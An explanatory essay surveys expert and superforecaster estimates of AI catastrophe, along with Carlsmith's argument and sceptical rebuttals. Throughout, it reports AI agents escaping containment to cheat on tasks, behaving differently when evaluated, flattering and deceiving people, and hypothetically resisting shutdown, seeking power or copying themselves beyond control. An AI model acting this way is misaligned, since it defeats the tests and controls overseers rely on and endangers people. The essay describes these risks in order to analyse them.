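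Months of argument did little to close the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Institute got much the same result from a smaller adversarial collaboration in 2023.

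Sceptics like the finding that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk than those who were worst at it. The economist Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), notes that the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from any cause at 0.4 per cent, while the worst fifth put it at 7 per cent. Among experts the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. Clancy suggests that the people who best understood the opposing arguments were less worried.

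Part of the explanation may be that people tend to assume others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate is far above the median will usually guess too high for everyone else. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. But this tendency alone would put the people who best predicted others' estimates at their own group's median, and their estimates were well below it. The result somewhat favours the sceptics, though predicting opinions well is very different from being right about extinction.

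### How the forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

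However, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
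| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts may have scored better on the AI questions just because people who specialise in a technology expect more progress from it, which helps their scores when progress is fast. Their better scores are therefore weak evidence that they understand AI better or that their risk estimates deserve more trust. On the climate questions, the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but they scored worse because progress was slower than they expected. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

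The Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The typical participant failed to beat two crude formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and a formula that never predicts a disaster does well when none occurs.

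The errors on AI still matter because the superforecasters' low estimates rested partly on doubts that powerful AI would arrive soon. On a separate questionnaire, they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, or 1 per cent assuming that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. That assumption raised their estimate more than fourfold, but left it well below the experts' 3 per cent. Expecting slower progress therefore explains some of the gap between the groups, but much of it remains unexplained.

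### The expert panel of 2026

XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed people regularly since June 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, including heavily cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

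Experts and superforecasters on this panel mostly agree about the pace of AI. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median member of each group gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer, and the superforecasters had raised theirs more.

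These forecasts may still underestimate the pace of progress. In the same wave, experts forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

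The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), an AI catastrophe is one in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of people within five years. Panellists gave separate estimates for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities were:

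| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither row is the panel's overall estimate. In 2025 the average expert predicted that, in 2030, 28 per cent of panellists would choose "slow" as the best description of progress up to then and 23 per cent would choose "rapid", leaving about half for a scenario in between. The typical expert's overall figure for 2100 therefore probably lies between 2 and 10 per cent. The AI experts in the XPT gave 12 per cent for almost the same event. LEAP recruited people whom policymakers would consult about AI in general, rather than specialists in risks to humanity, which may account for some of the difference.

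The fivefold difference between the rows by 2100 also doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths. If progress is slow, the most likely reason is that the technology was harder to build than expected, and panellists may have adjusted their view of its dangers accordingly. Optimists and pessimists alike did give a reason to think speed itself is dangerous, which is that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

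Most of the experts and superforecasters expect a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Panellists most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as the causes. Superforecasters were the most pessimistic of the three groups here, although they were very doubtful about extinction in the XPT. They evidently don't think AI is safe, but many of them doubt that a bad accident would lead to the end of humanity. Even the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, would be 16 million times the 50 deaths in this question.

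A count of deaths also leaves out some of what people fear most from AI. For example, the median expert estimated that if progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. That could happen without the kind of catastrophe in the table.

### What safety leaders think

The highest estimates come from people who work on these risks. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent. Nine people said 70 per cent or more, and nobody said less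 than 5.

The question did not mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the side effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The word "disempowerment" also caused confusion. Some respondents counted only a future in which human values are lost. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Comparing the 25 per cent with the XPT's figures for extinction alone therefore exaggerates the disagreement, although definitions are unlikely to explain all of it.

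These people also expect AGI early, with a median date of 2033 for a system able to automate more than 90 per cent of jobs. Within the group, those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in timing account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

Selection probably matters more. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 think the risk is 30 per cent and 900 think it is 2 per cent. Half of the worried researchers move into safety work, as do 2 per cent of the others. The safety field then has 50 worried members and 18 unworried ones, so its median estimate is 30 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the original group, even though nobody learned anything by joining. The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards worried people, and some members of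 the field complained that the invitations had favoured one circle close to effective altruism.

Safety specialists' answers are still worth considering, even if many entered the field because they were already worried about AI. People who spend years on a problem may come to see dangers that others miss, and specialists in other fields also chose their subject because they thought it important. But a single survey can't separate what people learned from what they already believed. That would require recording people's estimates before they enter the field and again years later, and comparing them with the estimates of people who went into other work.

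When asked where their community should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 safety leaders chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. On balance, they leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. This counts against the idea that safety leaders just promote a single story about rogue machines.

### Percentages and odds

All these figures depend on people being able to tell one small probability from another. The Institute's 2023 report on the XPT includes the test that lowered estimates of extinction almost a millionfold, which critics often quote as a 750,000-fold difference. The participants were 912 college graduates from a public survey, not superforecasters or experts.

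When asked for percentages, this group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 per cent for extinction by AI. The Institute then showed them ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn child becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to estimate again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, a 750,000-fold drop, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, a 600,000-fold drop.

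The Institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so this test can't separate their effects. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the Institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest odds still on it. Perhaps they were copying a number from the page, or perhaps they meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me" and would have picked the lowest odds on any scale. Either way, 1 in 30 million isn't a considered estimate, and neither was the original 2 per cent.

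Karger's favourite example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a podcast host asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave a figure of about 15 per cent. Someone who considers 15 per cent a low probability will give high estimates without feeling alarmed.

Examples can also raise estimates and make them more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that a given American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she said 1 in 70,000, and the real figure is around 1 in 50,000. There are no such statistics for extinction, so we can't check whether examples improve those estimates too.

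Superforecasters and experts should be less suggestible than the public, because superforecasters practise with probabilities and many of the experts already had settled views. But the XPT's background notes on AI listed seven earlier estimates that could have served as anchors, and four of them were exactly 5 per cent. Both groups could read the same notes, so the list can't explain the gap between their estimates, though it may have raised both. As of September 2024, the Institute had not tested the odds format on either group. Even a tenfold reduction, much smaller than the one in the public survey, would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, slightly below the superforecasters' estimate.

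## The case for serious concern

Most survey respondents who give high estimates of catastrophic AI risk rely on roughly the same argument. AI may soon be better than people at most mental work. Training does not reliably give an AI system the aims its developers intended, and whatever its aims, it can usually pursue them better by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Competition leaves developers little time to correct mistakes, and some mistakes would be permanent.

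*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes one of the most careful cases for serious concern. Carlsmith, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, also lists many reasons to doubt his own conclusion.

### Machines that outperform people

Carlsmith sees no reason to treat human ability as a ceiling for AI, given the brain's physical limits. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles in that time. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

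He worries about systems that combine three properties. They outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they model the world well enough to represent what power over people would make possible. Ability alone does not worry him, since a chess program can beat every human player without threatening anyone. A system could have all three properties without being conscious.

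Some people support this step by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are more intelligent but physically weaker. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can choose how to build AI.

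In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070 at 65 per cent. Some people now expect them far sooner. Paul Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation. In an interview with Patel (2026) on 16 November 2026, he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. By contrast, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI around 2050, if it comes this century.

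### Aims that nobody chose

According to Bengio's post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (11 September 2026), developers first train a network to imitate human writing. They then adjust it by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, so that behaviour they reward becomes more likely. Developers do not write an AI system's aims into its code, as a programmer might write a tax rate into payroll software.

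The reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. When human raters score answers, for example, they may prefer a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth. Training then makes flattery more likely, although nobody intended it. Bengio expects such failures to become more severe as models improve, because a more capable system is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, including ones its developers never thought to forbid. He wrote the post after several months of incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means that it behaves as if it were pursuing what its training rewarded, not that it has feelings.

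Tests can reveal a system's bad aims unless it can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, lists this kind of awareness as a separate condition. Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

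This makes a good test result less reassuring. Suppose half of all new systems are safe, and safe systems always pass. If unsafe systems pass 10 per cent of the time, a system that passes is 91 per cent likely to be safe. If unsafe systems learn to pass 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent likelihood before the test.

### Why different aims lead to the same behaviour

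An AI system with the wrong aims would be a bigger problem if it pursued them outside its job. It might do so because very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. Suppose a hospital uses one AI to schedule operations and a fund uses another to trade shares. Neither can do its work after someone shuts it down, and both could do it better with more computing power and wider access to other systems. Bengio describes survival and control as "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". The argument therefore applies as much to an AI with a hundred different goals as to an AI with one.

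In Carlsmith's account, an AI might harm people without hating them, because they threatened to stop it or competed with it for resources. Geoffrey Hinton gave the same explanation in September 2026, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He said an AI could derive sub-goals that made it want to get rid of people, even if no human had asked it to do harm.

Carlsmith thinks this makes AI unlike other dangerous technologies. A capable AI with a reason to avoid correction would try to stop people from correcting it, whereas radioactive contamination, for example, is just hard to clean up.

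However, instrumental convergence shows only that power would be useful to many agents, not that every AI will try to get it. An AI that plans only to the end of a ten-minute task has little to gain from seizing a power station. Carlsmith also thinks developers could plausibly remove most of the tendency by training hard against any power-seeking they can see. But such training might instead produce systems that seek power only where nobody can see it.

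### Why correction might fail

Societies usually learn from accidents, which Carlsmith treats as a serious reason for hope. Reactor accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. He expects weaker AI systems to cause smaller disasters first, and governments and companies to respond with recalls, laws and perhaps bans, so a catastrophe would happen only if all of this failed to prevent it.

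Competition is one reason companies might release unsafe models. If making a new model safe takes an extra six months, a company that takes that time may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Researchers sometimes call this disadvantage an "alignment tax". Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to skip the extra safety work and the others to come under pressure to do the same. There would be even less time for that work if AI systems took over AI research, because dangerous failures might then come only months after the first harmless ones.

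Christiano adds the danger of theft. If a laboratory stopped work to examine a dangerous model, someone could steal the model and continue the work without examining it. A pause by the most careful developer would achieve little unless that developer had good security.

Bengio agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't think it is inevitable. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026) that companies had chosen to race and could choose to slow down. In his view, this part of the argument describes what will happen if nobody intervenes.

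Correction could also come too late. An AI with long-term aims might behave well for years, until it was strong enough to resist. By then it might have copied itself so widely that people could destroy every copy only by shutting down the internet. In Toronto, Christiano said it could also recruit human allies and spread confusion. If a government tried to switch it off, ordinary people might not know whether the government was fighting a rogue machine or abusing its own power. According to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on Hinton's interview with the Guardian, he said the problem unique to AI is that humanity gets no second chance if it takes over.

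### Near certainty or a serious chance

People who accept this argument differ over how strong it is. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) take the strongest position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was warning about superintelligence long before most researchers took it seriously. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they believe that humans would lose control of a superhuman AI unless something prevented it. They think conflict between humans and such an AI is nearly inevitable and would be as one-sided as a chess game between a person and a modern computer.

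Yudkowsky doubts that anything will prevent an AI catastrophe. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls an April 2022 post, nominally an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. Someone could fully agree with it and still have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Some sympathetic readers also find the title too confident. *Book Review*, posted on a forum for people interested in AI risk, suggests changing it to "everyone (probably) dies".

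Bengio, Hinton and Christiano think catastrophe is likely enough to demand action, but do not call it nearly certain. Bengio gave the Security Council no percentage estimate of the risk. He called the dangers "real and imminent" but the future "uncertain and debated". On 24 November 2026, CBS News quoted another of his warnings in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

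Hinton gives numbers but doesn't treat them as measurements. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction, Hinton called 10 per cent a not unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knows how to make a good one, according to the Chinese report *"AI教父"辛顿* (凤凰网科技, 2026). He once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thinks it may be ten or less. In the Guardian interview, which 字母榜 covered in October, his figure was 10 to 20 per cent over the coming decades. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity.

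Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has complained that Hinton's number is not based on science or research. Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction but trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10 per cent chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. His reply concedes much of Huang's point. Hinton also called an estimate of 1 per cent silly, and it is hard to see how he can rule that out if nobody knows how to estimate the risk. But the same ignorance makes it hard for anyone else to call the risk negligible, and Hinton's case for concern may not require more than that.

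Christiano's current estimate is the most striking because it covers such a short period. In September he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In the November interview with Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and "significantly more than" 10 per cent if developers race ahead without precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

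Christiano thinks superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in that year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply that a reckless race to build it would end in a takeover more than three times in ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress was rapid. The events differ, since a takeover need not kill anyone, and the panel answered before the autumn's AI advances. Even so, Christiano is far more worried than the panel's typical expert.

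These differences affect what people recommend. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone gains little from a safety measure that lowers the risk from 98 to 96 per cent and will want nobody to build it, while someone who starts from 10 per cent may think better security and a year of research are well worth having. The two camps also disagree about tone. A different *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the more moderate camp "incrementalists", who think cautious language keeps governments and companies listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of such language and would respond to a blunt warning.

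### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tried to quantify the argument by dividing it into six premises about the period up to 2070 and giving each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. For each premise, the table also shows the probability that it and all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that is powerful, makes plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
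| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40 per cent figures reduce the total most. Carlsmith thought that ordinary testing would expose many unsafe systems and that companies would have good reasons not to release them. He also noted that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the defeat of humanity. He gave 95 per cent to the last premise because he saw little reason to expect an AI to become kinder as it became more intelligent. For example, a chess program designed to lose still plays to lose after its designers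 improve it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Expecting powerful AI sooner could not alone explain the increase. Even if the first premise were certain, multiplying his original probabilities for the other premises would give only 7.9 per cent, so he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise or about dangers that the premises leave out.

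The table also helps show where Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. If the first two premises are true, his original figures imply a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). Someone 90 per cent sure of each of the last four premises would get 66 per cent. This argument makes catastrophe nearly certain only for someone who is nearly certain of every premise.

Critics from the more worried side think the method understates the risk, partly because the premises are correlated. In a simple example, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Three bad events each have an 80 per cent chance if it is hard and a 20 per cent chance if it is easy. Each event has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5 per cent. But the true chance of all three is 26 per cent, the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, because when one happens, alignment is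 probably hard and the others become more likely.

Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But he admits that it is hard to properly imagine a world in which the first three premises have come true, and so to raise the probability of the fourth as much as one should. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises will always lower the result. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The agreement proves little, though, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

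The other reason is that catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For instance, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith agrees that his figure is a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects more fundamentally that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and mentions a similar concern from Soares. Multiplying a chain of probabilities tends to make the final outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is disaster or survival. If safety requires four things to go right, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of safety is only 41 per cent.

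Sceptics object that every number in the table is a guess, and much of the evidence for this comes from Carlsmith himself. His low and high guesses for the premises give totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it, and that such specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong. Small changes in the probabilities also have a large effect on the result. Raising each of the first five by a fifth takes it from 5 to 13 per cent, and lowering each by a fifth takes it to 1.7 per cent.

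The 5 per cent figure therefore deserves little weight as a forecast. The premises are more useful, because someone who thinks the risk is negligible can say which one they reject. If they answer "the third one, because testing will catch it", others can examine that claim.

### Catastrophe without a rebellious machine

Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes, so it leaves out disasters in which AI does what somebody tells it to do. In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio listed catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power alongside loss of control.

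The concern about misuse is that AI could give dangerous skills to people who now lack them. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would release a deadly engineered virus if they knew how. If only 30,000 people know how, and they are no more malicious than anyone else, there is about a 0.3 per cent chance that any of them would do it. If AI gave everybody the skill, all 800 could try. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory experience, and AI can help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. But aligning AI better with users' wishes would not solve this problem, because the AI would be obeying its user.

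AI could concentrate power. A ruler who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that did the same work could remove that check, even if they never disobeyed an order.

People could gradually lose influence without a terrorist or dictator causing it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, hosts the March 2026 *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which warns against replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Ordinary competition could lead to this loss of influence. A company that lets AI set prices and choose suppliers may outperform one that waits for managers to decide, so other companies follow. Governments now depend on people's work and taxes, which gives them a reason to care what people want. If AI did most of the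 work and produced most of the revenue, that reason would weaken, even though nobody had decided to hand over control.

This route is the hardest to assess. People would still have votes and could still own the machines, and they might have decades to change course. But there would be no obvious disaster to prompt a response, and much of Carlsmith's optimism about rogue AI depends on people responding to such disasters.

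### What the worried side asks for

At the Security Council, Bengio called for reversing the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to release. He also wants governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and to require developers to carry liability insurance and report security incidents. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he compared the controls he wants to those on nuclear arms. Hinton wants to slow development and put far more effort into working out how people could live alongside a superintelligent AI.

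Christiano makes the more specific request that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He thinks the repairs would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view.

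The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which proposed no particular policy, it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. The institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in an early newsletter, and its website later showed 134,015. The newsletter lists Bengio, Hinton and eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

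Stuart Russell, who signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, says in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Whether it would work as a ban depends on how strictly governments applied its conditions. Experts disagree widely about the danger, and if a determined minority could prevent the required "broad scientific consensus", the prohibition might last indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome that. A signatory who thinks the risk is 10 per cent, and hopes that superintelligence will cure diseases, has more reason to ask how much agreement would be enough.

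## The case that fear of catastrophe is overstated or misdirected

People who think the fear of AI catastrophe is exaggerated disagree with one another almost as much as with Bengio or Yudkowsky. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to become very capable but doubt that capability will quickly turn into power. Yann LeCun thinks today's methods lack essential parts and will be replaced by ones that engineers can control. Critics such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Jack Stilgoe object to the focus on extinction itself, which they think serves AI companies and draws attention away from people AI is harming now.

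### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that it will transform economies over decades, as earlier inventions did. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", and they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

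They divide technological progress into stages that move at different speeds. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products, *adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the spread of that use through society. A laboratory might release a better model in March, and a software firm might use it by June to build a tool that drafts hospital discharge letters. Each hospital still has to test the tool, retrain its doctors and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Medicine as a whole changes only when thousands of hospitals have done this.

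Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

AI also learns more slowly where mistakes can hurt people. The program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because developers had to make the cars safe enough for each new set of roads before the cars could learn from driving there. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI could do serious damage.

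Slow diffusion would give institutions time to react but would not by itself keep AI under control, so Narayanan and Kapoor add a second argument. They split the fear of losing control into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then escape control. They think people who fear superintelligence have largely given up on preventing the first step and rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

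Engineers can already limit the harm an AI might do without relying on it to have good aims. An AI that pays a company's invoices could have access to a single account with a daily limit, and a separate program could freeze the account if payments looked strange. Staff could audit the system before and after installing it, and the company could make payments reversible for a day.

Safeguards that rely on human approval require the people in charge to resist manipulation. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, human approval would be a much weaker safeguard.

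Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want control over their AI, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber, which was even laxer, had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to trace a harm to one company's algorithm and regulators were slow to act. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap because an army that fears losing a war has stronger reasons than a taxi company to hand decisions to machines before anyone has tested them properly.

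### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much responsibility. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them instead, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran a factory.

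Testing would catch a system too stupid or literal-minded to behave well, but perhaps not one that behaves well only during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but see it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and keep safeguards outside the model in case these methods miss it. People who fear superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable system would defeat all these checks. Both sides are predicting how detection and deception will develop in systems that nobody has built.

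Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" to mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements showed which. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

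The distinction is a good reason to pay for research, but it doesn't make a risk small. Before the extra measurements, 2 per cent was the right figure to plan with. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that empirical evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences between their worldview and that of the safety community. If so, research on misalignment probably won't settle the question as cleanly as the telescope measurements did.

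### Resilience instead of bans

Narayanan and Kapoor most oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they call *nonproliferation*. These include licences to build advanced models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such rules would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

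A defence that relies on secrecy also fails as soon as any one holder fails to protect the secret. Suppose five laboratories each have a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance per year of having it stolen or leaked. The chance that all five avoid this for five years is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent.

Some skeptics of catastrophic AI risk prefer *resilience*, meaning measures that limit harm whatever its source. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Hospitals and power grids can use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Email providers can filter out fraudulent messages, which works better than relying on language models to refuse to write them, since a model cannot tell whether a persuasive email is meant for marketing or fraud.

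Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of computing. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and officials later removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Software worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was better browsers, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than limits on who could own a computer.

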